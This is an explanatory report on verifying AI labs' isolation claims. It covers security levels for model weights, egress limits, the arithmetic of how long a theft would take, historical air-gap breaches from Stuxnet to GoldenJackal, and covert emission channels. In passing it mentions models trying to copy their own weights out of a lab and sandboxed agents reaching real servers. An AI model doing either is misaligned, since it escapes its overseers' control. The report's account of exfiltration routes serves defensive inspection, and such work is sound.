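# Can inspectors verify that an AI lab's isolation exists as claimed?

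## What an AI lab claims when it says its systems are isolated

A large AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, the file takes up terabytes and costs far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights still needs suitable hardware, and software that matches the model's architecture, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights. The thief can then run the copy without the lab's filters or monitoring, and the lab cannot recover it.

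For this reason, labs say they keep weights apart from the internet. They also say they isolate AI agents during testing. An agent is a model that acts by issuing a command for a computer to execute, reading the result, and issuing the next command. To find out what an agent can do, including whether it can break into other computers, testers give it a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which its commands take effect. The model itself usually runs on the lab's own servers, and only its commands reach the sandbox. Testers seal the sandbox so that an agent told to attack a practice target can't reach a real one. In 2026, some of these environments turned out to have a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three incidents to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment.

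Isolation therefore means both that model weights must not leave the lab and that agents must not reach outside systems, and the two can fail in different ways. A useful theft of weights requires moving a lot of data. RAND doubted that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use to anyone, so a slow enough leak could go on for years before it did harm. With an agent, volume hardly matters, since one short request to a real server can already be an intrusion. A cap on outgoing data is therefore a serious defence for weights but does almost nothing for a sandbox. Both claims are at stake when a model tries to copy its own weights out of the lab. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, had such cases in mind when she urged labs to treat their models as a new kind of insider threat (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights).

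Neither claim covers the lab's ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training technique isn't contained in a single file that the lab can lock away, and that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey it.

### One word for several arrangements

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside and data moves only when a person carries it. A private network that joins several sites over encrypted lines but has no link to the internet is a little looser. A protected group of servers with a few managed connections, each for a stated purpose, is looser still. Many sandboxes are of this third kind. For example, an agent that writes software needs software packages, so the testers let it fetch them from one approved server and block everything else. An approved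 connection like this is called a declared path.

Engineers use "isolated" for all of these because each arrangement starts from a rule that nothing passes and then adds exceptions. Some exceptions are commercial, since a lab that sells access to its model over the internet has to let questions in and answers out. RAND took that kind of constant availability as a working assumption. For a model in public use, the most a lab can claim is that data and actions can leave only by the declared paths.

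An inspector, meaning any outside person who checks the claim, first needs the list of declared paths. A single working connection refutes the claim if the lab has declared no paths, but if it has declared six, that connection may be one of them.

### RAND's five levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs, sorted attackers into five levels of capability, and listed the protection that would probably stop attackers at each level.

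| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND asked for on isolation and output |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and a log of who opened the weights; no isolation |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a block on stray copies or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites; staff work through restricted interfaces, for example one that releases less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or on an isolated network |
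| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage with defined connections; a hardware cap on total output, for example 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation with at most 50 gigabytes leaving per month by all routes, or special tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights |

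In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach security level 5 (SL5). Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Output limits caused "heated debate", according to RAND. Some experts considered them very useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and severely disruptive to ordinary work.

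RAND also warned that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a lab that announces "we are at SL3" is reporting its own interpretation of a benchmark, which can be generous. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. In the same talk she mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out.

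### The SL5 standard of 2026

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made the first attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into a specification in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a version 0.1 draft dated March 2026 and posted publicly in May. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. They hope that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The attacker they assume is an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

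The design has an outer and an inner zone. The lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models in the outer zone, the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues call this network air-gapped because it has no external connections, but it may span several data centres and even offices in San Francisco, linked by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. An inspector at such a site would find cables leaving the building and would have to establish that they end at another approved site and nowhere else, which is much harder than checking whether a cable exists.

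The network contains the weight enclaves, which hold every system that accesses the weights directly: training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to get answers) and research into the model's inner workings. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities are not allowed to have a direct network link.

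Code and questions go into an enclave, and answers come out. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth, the amount of data that can leave per second, protects the weights at that boundary. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit so that it holds even after an attacker has defeated the software undetected. They explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary. Where it is not, the lab needs some other control. They suggest that the lab stay within the limit by stripping the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or aggregating results before sending them. The lab can also have the strongest model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the outer network then carry out.

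Anything too big for the limit travels on encrypted physical media. Somebody carries a drive.

This makes it hard to train a model across several sites. Each site computes gradients, the corrections to apply to the weights, and shares them with the others. There is one correction per weight, so a full uncompressed exchange is roughly the size of the model, and a cap low enough to protect the weights also stops the exchange. Thiergart and colleagues accept that distributed training "may prove infeasible" under their rule. They mention a speculative workaround, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites swap gradients once a day on physical media. They leave open, and invite evidence on, whether a long-distance line can withstand a state attacker at all, even with several encryptors in a row. If it can, there is a case for relaxing the rule.

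Other gaps in the draft directly affect inspection. It does not yet give a figure for the bandwidth limit, only the principle that the limit should depend on model size and threat. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility, and the appendix lists as unresolved whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

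The draft gives less attention to agents than to weights. It places research experiments run by AI models in confined environments in the outer network, outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to help substantially against a misaligned model too, but this version contains no measures specific to that threat. Even if a lab met every requirement in the draft, an inspector would still need to examine its claim about agents.

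### What labs say about their own isolation

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave a system. They were among more than 100 security controls that came with ASL-3, a level in the company's own safety policy aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. The reasoning is the same as in the SL5 draft. Model weights are so large that a thief has to move an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult. The announcement doesn't give a rate, and the company reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out not to need them.

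Anthropic wrote that imposing the limits had forced it to understand how data was flowing out of its internal systems, which it presumably understood less well before. A lab can sincerely believe its list of these paths is complete and still be missing some.

Anthropic's position on full isolation shifted several times within a year. In February 2026 it proposed to simulate, on a very small scale, how its work would run on isolated networks with "green lines" for limited remote connections. The proposal is preserved in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of retired targets. In May the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September and said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In the 19 October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it reported a working prototype. It had also looked into which systems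 would take longest to change for air-gapped operation, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic had put most of the effort into measuring lost productivity and had largely deferred work on physical security.

That amounts to a prototype, a first set of controls going into production, and a plan. Anthropic does not claim in the roadmap that its production weights are air-gapped today, and a reader would be wrong to apply the update's term "air-gapped" to the whole company. Anthropic also redacted some of the public roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, but employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text. About two of the more than 100 pages in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cover the security of model weights.

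The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed other labs' security plans in an undated essay. According to the essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have changed their frameworks since, so this account may be out of date as of late 2026.

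### How long a theft would take

The case for egress limits comes down to one division: time equals size divided by rate.

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, copying the whole model out would take about 4.4 hours. It would take about 185 days at 1 megabit per second and about 507 years at 1,000 bits per second.

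These figures overstate the defender's advantage, because a thief need not take all the weights at full precision. RAND warned that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for any given input. A portion of such a model's weights (25 percent in RAND's example) might already provide dangerous capabilities. Combining the two savings could reduce what a thief needs to copy to about one-sixteenth of the full file.

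| Outbound limit | Full copy, 2 TB | 4-bit copy, 0.5 TB | A quarter of the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 bits per second | 507 years | 127 years | 32 years |

RAND advised labs to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. The last column shows one-sixteenth of the actual size.

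At RAND's own SL5 figure of 50 gigabytes a month, the full 2-terabyte copy would take 40 months to move, the 4-bit copy ten months, and a quarter of the 4-bit copy about ten weeks. The cap slows a theft, but somebody still has to notice it before the copying is finished. Limits per person also have to be added up. RAND suggested that researchers might each get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a ceiling of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could move the same 50 gigabytes a month.

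A limit near the bottom row of the table need not stop people from working. RAND gave the example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 890 bits per second. It said a researcher cannot read more than about 100 bits per second.

But the division applies only to data sent over the limited connection. Someone with a portable drive could carry 2 terabytes out of the building as fast as they can walk.

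### Six things to check separately

"Our systems are isolated" bundles several statements of fact, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the next.

1. *Where all the copies are.* A lab may keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, besides backups. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways round an otherwise good system. The copies may also sit on other companies' machines. A critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weight security is at most as good as the security of the firms that supply the computing. (RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety policy.)

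2. *Which paths exist.* This means the declared ones and any others, and a path need not look like a network cable. At SL4 RAND would have labs remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules from the protected machines, and take out or glue up their USB ports.

3. *How much each path can carry.* Here the arithmetic comes in, along with the question of what enforces the limit. A thin cable keeps its limit whatever the software does. A limit in software lasts only as long as the software stays uncompromised.

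4. *Who can open them.* If one administrator can raise the cap alone, the cap is a setting. At SL3 RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies of the weights, and would require several approvals, one from a senior executive, for each full copy. Its experts disagreed sharply over how few people should have access at all. Some wanted the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

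5. *What an agent can reach.* The relevant viewpoint is from inside the sandbox, with whatever permissions the agent actually has on the day. A declared path has a far end, and the far end may have connections of its own. An approved package server that can itself talk to the internet is a different thing from one that cannot.

6. *How soon anyone would notice a breach.* For weights, this has to be shorter than the time in the table above. RAND observed that most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before discovery, which is a poor match for a cap that gives the lab ten months. For an agent there may be no margin at all, because the harm can be done in the first request.

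Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. A hardware cap on the main enclave does not protect a forgotten copy on a research server, and an inspector with a complete inventory of copies still does not know whether the sandbox is isolated.

### Why a test can refute isolation but cannot establish it

The obvious way to check a boundary is to try to cross it. At SL4, RAND wants software inside the protected system that keeps trying to contact an internet endpoint, and a human team that starts from the server holding the weights and looks for ways out. Thiergart and colleagues build on a US government control that calls for exfiltration tests (trial attempts to get data out), but they let each lab decide how often to run them.

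If testers breach the isolation through a path the lab has not declared, the lab's claim is false. A failed attempt shows only that certain methods did not work against a certain configuration on a certain day, whereas the lab's claim covers every route, including those the testers have not thought of.

The difficulty is older than AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program passed nothing on. Blocking the obvious exits, such as files and messages to other programs, was not enough. The program might encode the data in the customer's bill. It might also vary how heavily it loaded the machine, so that another program on the same machine could read the data from the changes in load. Lampson called channels of this last kind covert, because nobody had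 designed them to carry information. A covert channel needs only something that one program can influence and another can observe, and a computer has many such things.

No fixed list of tests can cover every route an attacker might use. An inspector who wants positive evidence of isolation must examine how the system is built: what hardware is present, what it connects to, and which limits would hold no matter what software an attacker controlled. Test results still count, in proportion to the testers' skill, time and access. If an experienced team with the wiring plans fails to get through in three weeks, that is much stronger evidence than an afternoon's scan from one machine, though even that team will have tried only the routes it could imagine.

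## Malware that crossed air gaps, from Stuxnet onward

Attackers have been getting malware into networks with no internet connection for about twenty years. In most public cases the route was ordinary, such as a USB drive used to move files or a contractor's connection that the security staff had overlooked. The operators had generally believed their networks were out of reach. Officials at one Indian nuclear plant publicly said that its network was out of reach a day before the company confirmed an infection.

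All of these networks belonged to armies, governments and nuclear plants, which have been isolating computers for much longer than AI labs have.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It is a worm, malware that copies itself from one computer to another. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's operators relied on tight site security and on having no internet connection to the computers that controlled the centrifuges. An attacker abroad therefore needed someone to carry the malware inside, knowingly or not.

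The best evidence about the worm's route is a log it carried. Whenever the worm infected a computer, it added the machine's name and network address to the log, which travelled with the next copy. Symantec, a security company, analysed more than 3,000 files of the worm and traced the 2009 and 2010 versions back to five organisations. *Stuxnet* (2014), from the rival company Kaspersky, identifies the five using more than 2,000 files that Kaspersky collected over two years. Four were Iranian firms in industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, the main maker of Iran's centrifuges, though the name in the log also fits another company.

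According to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014), the Symantec researcher Liam O'Murchu concluded from these logs that every Stuxnet infection had started outside Natanz. An early story had been that the worm escaped from the plant. One of the five firms, Behpajooh, was infected in March 2010. A month later the worm spread to what was probably Iran's largest steelmaker, and from there to thousands of computers, some in Russia and Belarus.

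The last step, from the five firms into the plant, is less certain. The journalist Kim Zetter, in a book passage quoted by Ars Technica, thought the attackers had probably chosen the firms because they were Natanz contractors whose employees could bring Stuxnet in. *More on Stuxnet*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a similar analysis, which said that contractors had weaker security than the plant and would sooner or later take their laptops and USB sticks on site. This explanation fits the logs well but is an inference. Kaspersky called the strategy "probably successful" and noted that nobody knew for certain which installation was the target.

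USB drives probably don't fully explain how Stuxnet spread. The attackers finished building the 2009 version on 22 June, and it infected its first computer, at the automation firm Foolad Technic, a few hours later. That left almost no time for a drive to travel, so Kaspersky considered it very unlikely that one caused the first infection.

Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an older version, which somebody submitted to a malware scanning service in November 2007 and which may have begun operating as early as November 2005. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, had played "a crucial role" in releasing Stuxnet at Natanz in 2007. The newspaper had interviewed dozens of people involved, including 19 from the two Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

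It is unclear how van Sabben would have done it. In one account he installed the malware on a water pump, but OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* cautions that it is not established that he used this method or knew about it. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, told IO+ that the first version of the malware needed physical access to the plant, "possibly" by van Sabben, with a USB stick or perhaps a pump. De Volkskrant's account has also changed, since in 2019 it credited an Iranian engineer. Van Sabben cannot be asked, because he died in a motorbike crash two years after the sabotage. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* says the debate that followed in the Netherlands was about what the Dutch services had known and whether they had told ministers.

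The Dutch report and the contractor account can both be right, since they concern different versions of the worm.

VirusBlokAda, a little-known security firm, found Stuxnet on a client's computer in June 2010 (Zetter, 2011). By then the 2009 version had been circulating for a year. Symantec did not reveal what the 2007 sample was until February 2013, more than five years after the scanning service had received it. Some malware of this kind has stayed hidden even longer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm SentinelOne had just uncovered fast16, sabotage malware from 2005. The usual estimate, repeated by TechCentral.ie (2014), is that Stuxnet damaged up to 1,000 centrifuges.

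If the contractor account is right, a register of every outside device that touched the control system would have shown the malware's path in advance. The register would have to cover laptops, drives and any new equipment with a computer in it, and list the company that brought each one. An inspector reading it would have seen that the isolation of Natanz depended on the security of several much smaller firms, although the register wouldn't have revealed the malware itself.

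### agent.btz

In October 2008, a young analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program trying to contact an outside computer from inside SIPRNet, the network that carries the US military's secret material. The malware, agent.btz, had also infected the network for top-secret material, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), which drew on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation.

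The military kept both networks apart from the public internet and trusted that separation. In *Lynn*, Garamone (2010) reported that William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, admitted officials had not believed before this breach that anyone could get into the classified networks. Lynn explained that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one.

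People did this because their jobs required it. Officers in the field used drives to download combat imagery and share reports, and many objected when the Pentagon banned the drives that November. The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026) similarly describes Air Force staff carrying mission-planning data to classified machines on discs and USB drives. People moved data several times a day between networks that the rules treated as separate.

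Accounts of the malware's origin differ, but all those cited here agree that it arrived on removable media. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody then inserted into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Officials who spoke to Nakashima thought it likely that someone in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that some officers who had worked on the clean-up were reluctant to blame any government. The malware was a variant of a three-year-old worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn conceded to Shachtman that it was not a very capable threat, but he thought this strengthened the case for a new strategy. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never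 identified the first infected one.

Getting data out seems to have been harder. To steal anything, agent.btz had to reach an outside computer, and Shachtman pointed out that the classified networks had "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. Officials later told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that the malware had reached its controller or that secret documents had gotten out. The separation may well have protected the secrets even though malware got in. Keeping data in is also what matters for model weights, although a drive that brings malware in can carry files out the next time someone removes it.

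The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how staff had configured them, and he "couldn't get an answer in over a month". An inspector who had asked the same questions a year earlier would have learned a lot without running any tests, because a military that did not know how many machines it had could not know which of them accepted USB drives.

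### Davis-Besse

The clearest case of an undeclared path is also the oldest in this section. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, which was spreading at random across the internet, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. According to *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to plant operators, the worm flooded the plant's network with traffic. A display of critical safety readings went down for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The control and protection systems kept working, and the reactor had been shut down since early 2002 because of a hole in its vessel head.

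Davis-Besse's network was not air-gapped. According to OODA Loop (2003), plant staff believed it was protected by a firewall, a device that blocks traffic the owner has not approved. The firewall did block the kind of traffic Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied some of the company's software had a leased data connection (a T1 line) that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's server, then spread over the T1 line to the corporate network and from there to the plant's network.

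In February 2002 the regulator had issued a security order warning operators about outside connections like this one, which bypassed their protection. Poulsen (2003) reported in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* that IT staff at FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers, who were responsible for the line. The line was still in place eleven months after the order.

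An inspector who read FirstEnergy's response to the order might well have been satisfied. Comparing the list of approved connections with the physical ones would have worked better. A leased line has to enter the building somewhere, and somebody pays for it every month, so tracing the cables or checking the telecoms bills could have revealed it.

FirstEnergy afterwards required its network staff to document all external connections. In a letter to the regulator, Edward Markey, a member of Congress, asked whether it would confirm for itself that engineers carried out its orders or "rely on assurances of IT personnel" (Markey 2003). He also asked why the notice had taken seven months and whether it would have appeared at all if he had not written. The incident had become public only in August, when the news site SecurityFocus reported it. The regulator's spokesman told Poulsen that the notice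 had gone through the usual bureaucratic process after FirstEnergy finished its own investigation. The regulator told Markey that the company had not violated its requirements, which he took as a sign that they might be inadequate.

A T1 line is slow by current standards, at about 1.5 megabits per second, but it could move a 2-terabyte model in about four months and a quarter of a 4-bit copy in about eight days. One forgotten line of this kind would make the egress limit on a lab's main connection pointless.

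### Kudankulam

In late October 2019, officials at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant, said that outsiders could not reach the plant's systems because they were all isolated. A day later the operator, Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL), confirmed that it had found malware, according to The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant*. India's computer emergency team had noticed the infection eight weeks earlier, on 4 September.

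The infected computer was on an internet-connected administrative network, which NPCIL said was separate from the critical one. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the minister responsible, Jitendra Singh, told parliament that the plant's control system had no connection to any external network, including the administrative one. In a statement on 4 November, quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019), the plant described its critical systems as "air-gapped and impossible to hack". An inspector can check whether systems are air-gapped by examining the equipment, but an air gap does not make them impossible to hack, as the Natanz attack had already shown.

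On 3 September, Pukhraj Singh, a former employee of India's signals intelligence agency, had passed on a warning about the intrusion. He disputed the official version. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant*, he wrote that the intruders had access at the level of a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions across a network, and that they had hit "extremely mission-critical targets". Government investigators found one infected personal computer. Singh's claim about the domain controller could be true without contradicting the minister, since administrative networks have domain controllers too, but his claim about the targets is harder to reconcile with the official account.

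World Nuclear News' *Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms* reports that the investigators came from the emergency team and the Department of Atomic Energy. That department also oversees NPCIL. The investigators' conclusion that the infection stayed on the administrative network may be correct, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

An inspector would want to know how information gets from the control system to the offices. Managers of a power station presumably want to see its output figures at their desks. If the figures arrive by cable, the two systems are connected, and the inspector needs to see what stops traffic from going the other way. If somebody carries them on a drive, the inspector can interview that person, and there should be a record of each trip.

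### Embassies and armies since 2019

GoldenJackal is an espionage group whose sponsor is unknown. *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), by the security company ESET, describes two campaigns against computers that had no internet connection. The first targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the second a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET thought it unusual for one group to have built two separate toolsets for this purpose within five years.

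The malware crossed the embassy's air gap on a USB drive that staff used on both sides. It first infected a computer with internet access, by a method ESET could not determine. When someone moved a drive from that computer to an isolated one, the drive carried the malware with it. The drive then brought back information about the isolated machine, which the connected computer sent to the attackers, and the next trip could deliver further programs. The attackers needed no accomplice inside the embassy, because staff moved the drive between computers as part of their normal work.

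ESET observed stolen files leaving through the connected computer and inferred that some other component must have copied them from the isolated one. Unfamiliar tools turned up in May 2022, and ESET identified the earlier attack on the embassy only after linking those tools to the group. The public learned in October 2024 of the tools used against the embassy, five years after their first known use in 2019.

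At the embassy, a log of the drives used on both networks would have recorded the same drives moving back and forth. Those drives could carry data in both directions, whatever the network diagram showed, and an inspector could have found this path without knowing anything about the malware.

A Japanese case shows that USB drives can bring malware into an organisation even when it checks them. In March 2024 the Ground Self-Defense Force, Japan's army, received eight fake USB sticks during disaster relief work after an earthquake. Six carried malware that analysts had previously linked to a Chinese hacking group. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026) relays these findings from the newspaper Nikkei, which had seen internal army documents. The army found out in February 2025, when a soldier near Osaka reported that his computer was slow. By then people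 had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

The army's rules required staff to scan external drives on receipt and again during use. Either the scans missed the malware or people skipped them, and an inspector who checked only that the rule existed would have found nothing wrong. Only eight drives were involved, so a record of where each one came from might have been more useful. Someone could have checked whether each drive could be traced to a manufacturer or an authorised seller before the first one was plugged into a computer.

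### What ESET found in seventeen toolkits

A wider survey suggests that these cases are representative. ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware toolkit built to work across an air gap and counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 ran on Windows, used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and were built for espionage. At least one was also built for sabotage.

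Most of the toolkits worked remotely, as GoldenJackal's did, through an infected computer with internet access. A few seem to have needed a collaborator on site to prepare the drive and collect the results. In about half, the malware could send data out of the isolated computer, but the attacker could not send it new instructions once it was in place. That would be enough to steal weights, because the thief knows in advance what to copy.

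ESET found no confirmed attack that had used sound, radio or any other covert physical channel, although academic researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks. It advised defenders to deal first with the methods attackers have already used. An inspector with limited time could reasonably follow that advice and start with removable drives.

The survey has two limits. First, the tools it covers would not run on the Linux servers that frontier labs mostly use to train their models, but a state that wanted the weights would write different ones. The second limit affects any list of known attacks. Security companies learn of new malware mainly from reports that their products send back automatically, and an air-gapped computer sends none. ESET called this a significant blind spot and thought it helped explain why several toolkits had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.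 It may also skew the count towards malware that uses USB drives, because a security product may spot the malware when a drive returns to a connected computer. Malware that never left the isolated side would be much harder to find.

### What has to cross the gap in an AI lab

An isolated computer that people use still needs software updates and repairs, and someone has to bring data in and take results out. These paths are, or should be, declared. Malware usually got in through them, though at Davis-Besse it came through a forgotten network line.

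A lab that followed the SL5 draft would use encrypted drives to move any data that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit. Encryption protects the contents if a courier loses the drive, but it doesn't help if the computer that writes the drive is already infected, because that computer will encrypt the malware along with everything else. The draft's rule that enclaves run only code the lab has signed is a better defence against this, provided the attacker hasn't compromised the signing process. Contractors will also visit to replace failed chips or service the cooling, and some will want to plug in a laptop.

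The size of the weights makes copying them easier to detect on removable drives as well as over cables. Copying a 2-terabyte model to a drive at 100 megabytes per second takes about five and a half hours, and the transfer would stand out in a log of how much data each machine writes to removable media, unless the lab routinely moves files of that size. Training datasets can run to terabytes, so an inspector should ask what the lab transfers in a normal week before deciding what counts as unusual.

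Most of the people who carried infected drives in these cases did not know they were doing anything wrong, unlike insiders who take data out on purpose. Staff who carry drives unwittingly have little reason to hide what they do, so an inspector can ask them. For example, the inspector can pick a recently installed program on the isolated side and have staff show who approved it, which machine it came from and what carried it across. If it came across on a drive that appears in no register, the inspector has found a path that the lab did not declare.

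## Leaks by sound, radio, light and heat

A working computer gives off sound, heat, light and weak radio waves that vary slightly with what it is doing, even when its network cable is unplugged. Someone outside may be able to record these emissions from an uninfected machine and work out what it was processing. The US government calls this problem TEMPEST, a name also used for protection against it. Malware may also deliberately vary the heat, noise or radio waves to send a message to a nearby receiver. This is a covert channel like the ones Lampson described, except that the signal crosses a room instead of staying within a shared computer.

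Intelligence agencies have exploited unintended emissions since at least 1960. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of malware using this kind of covert channel outside a laboratory.

### Unintended emissions

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a device from Bell Telephone. A researcher testing one at Bell noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He found he could read the original message from the spikes.

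The story comes from *TEMPEST*, an in-house NSA history that Jeffrey Friedman wrote in 1972, according to Schneier's *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (2009). The Army's Signal Corps did not believe that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and told Bell to prove it. Bell's engineers set up in a New York building about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

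Bell then built a shielded version of the machine. The Signal Corps turned it down because the casing trapped heat and made maintenance extremely difficult, and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. People more or less forgot the problem until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it and read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. A new rule required sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once to mask the signals, or get a waiver. Friedman admits that the 200 feet were "quite arbitrary", being the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain.

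Others were evidently interested in such leaks too. In 1962 a US officer in Japan found a carefully hidden antenna about 100 feet from his cipher centre, and by the next day it had disappeared. In 1964 the Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy. NSA specialists worried more about the cipher machines than about the overheard conversations, because ordinary microphones could record the machines' sounds well enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. These finds don't prove that anyone read a message. The British had more definite success in 1960, when they found plain text leaking along the encrypted telex cable of the French embassy in London.

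In 1985, Wim van Eck of the Dutch telephone company showed the public how easy it could be to eavesdrop on computer screens. His *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* reported reading them from a distance with a slightly modified television set. He got a clear picture at about 50 metres, or 10 metres if the display had a metal case, and estimated a maximum range of about 1 kilometre. In a London test with the BBC, his team parked a van with a tall antenna in broad daylight, and none of the many people who watched asked what the team was doing.

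Every display he measured stayed within the proposed civilian limits on radio interference. Those limits exist to protect radio and television reception, so an inspector can't take a compliance label as evidence that a display is safe from eavesdropping. According to *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, some flat screens are at least as vulnerable as the old tubes, and the equipment for eavesdropping has become accessible to amateurs.

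At an AI lab, a screen may show passwords, research notes or an agent's transcript. An eavesdropper who wanted the model weights would probably need something inside the machine to transmit them, because labs don't display terabytes of weights on screens.

### Signals that malware sends on purpose

*On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2013) described computers that pass data to one another using sound people cannot hear. The machines could relay keystrokes over several hops. The work caused enough alarm that the researchers' institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, explained that it developed no malware and had demonstrated only a channel between "hypothetical instantiations" of malware.

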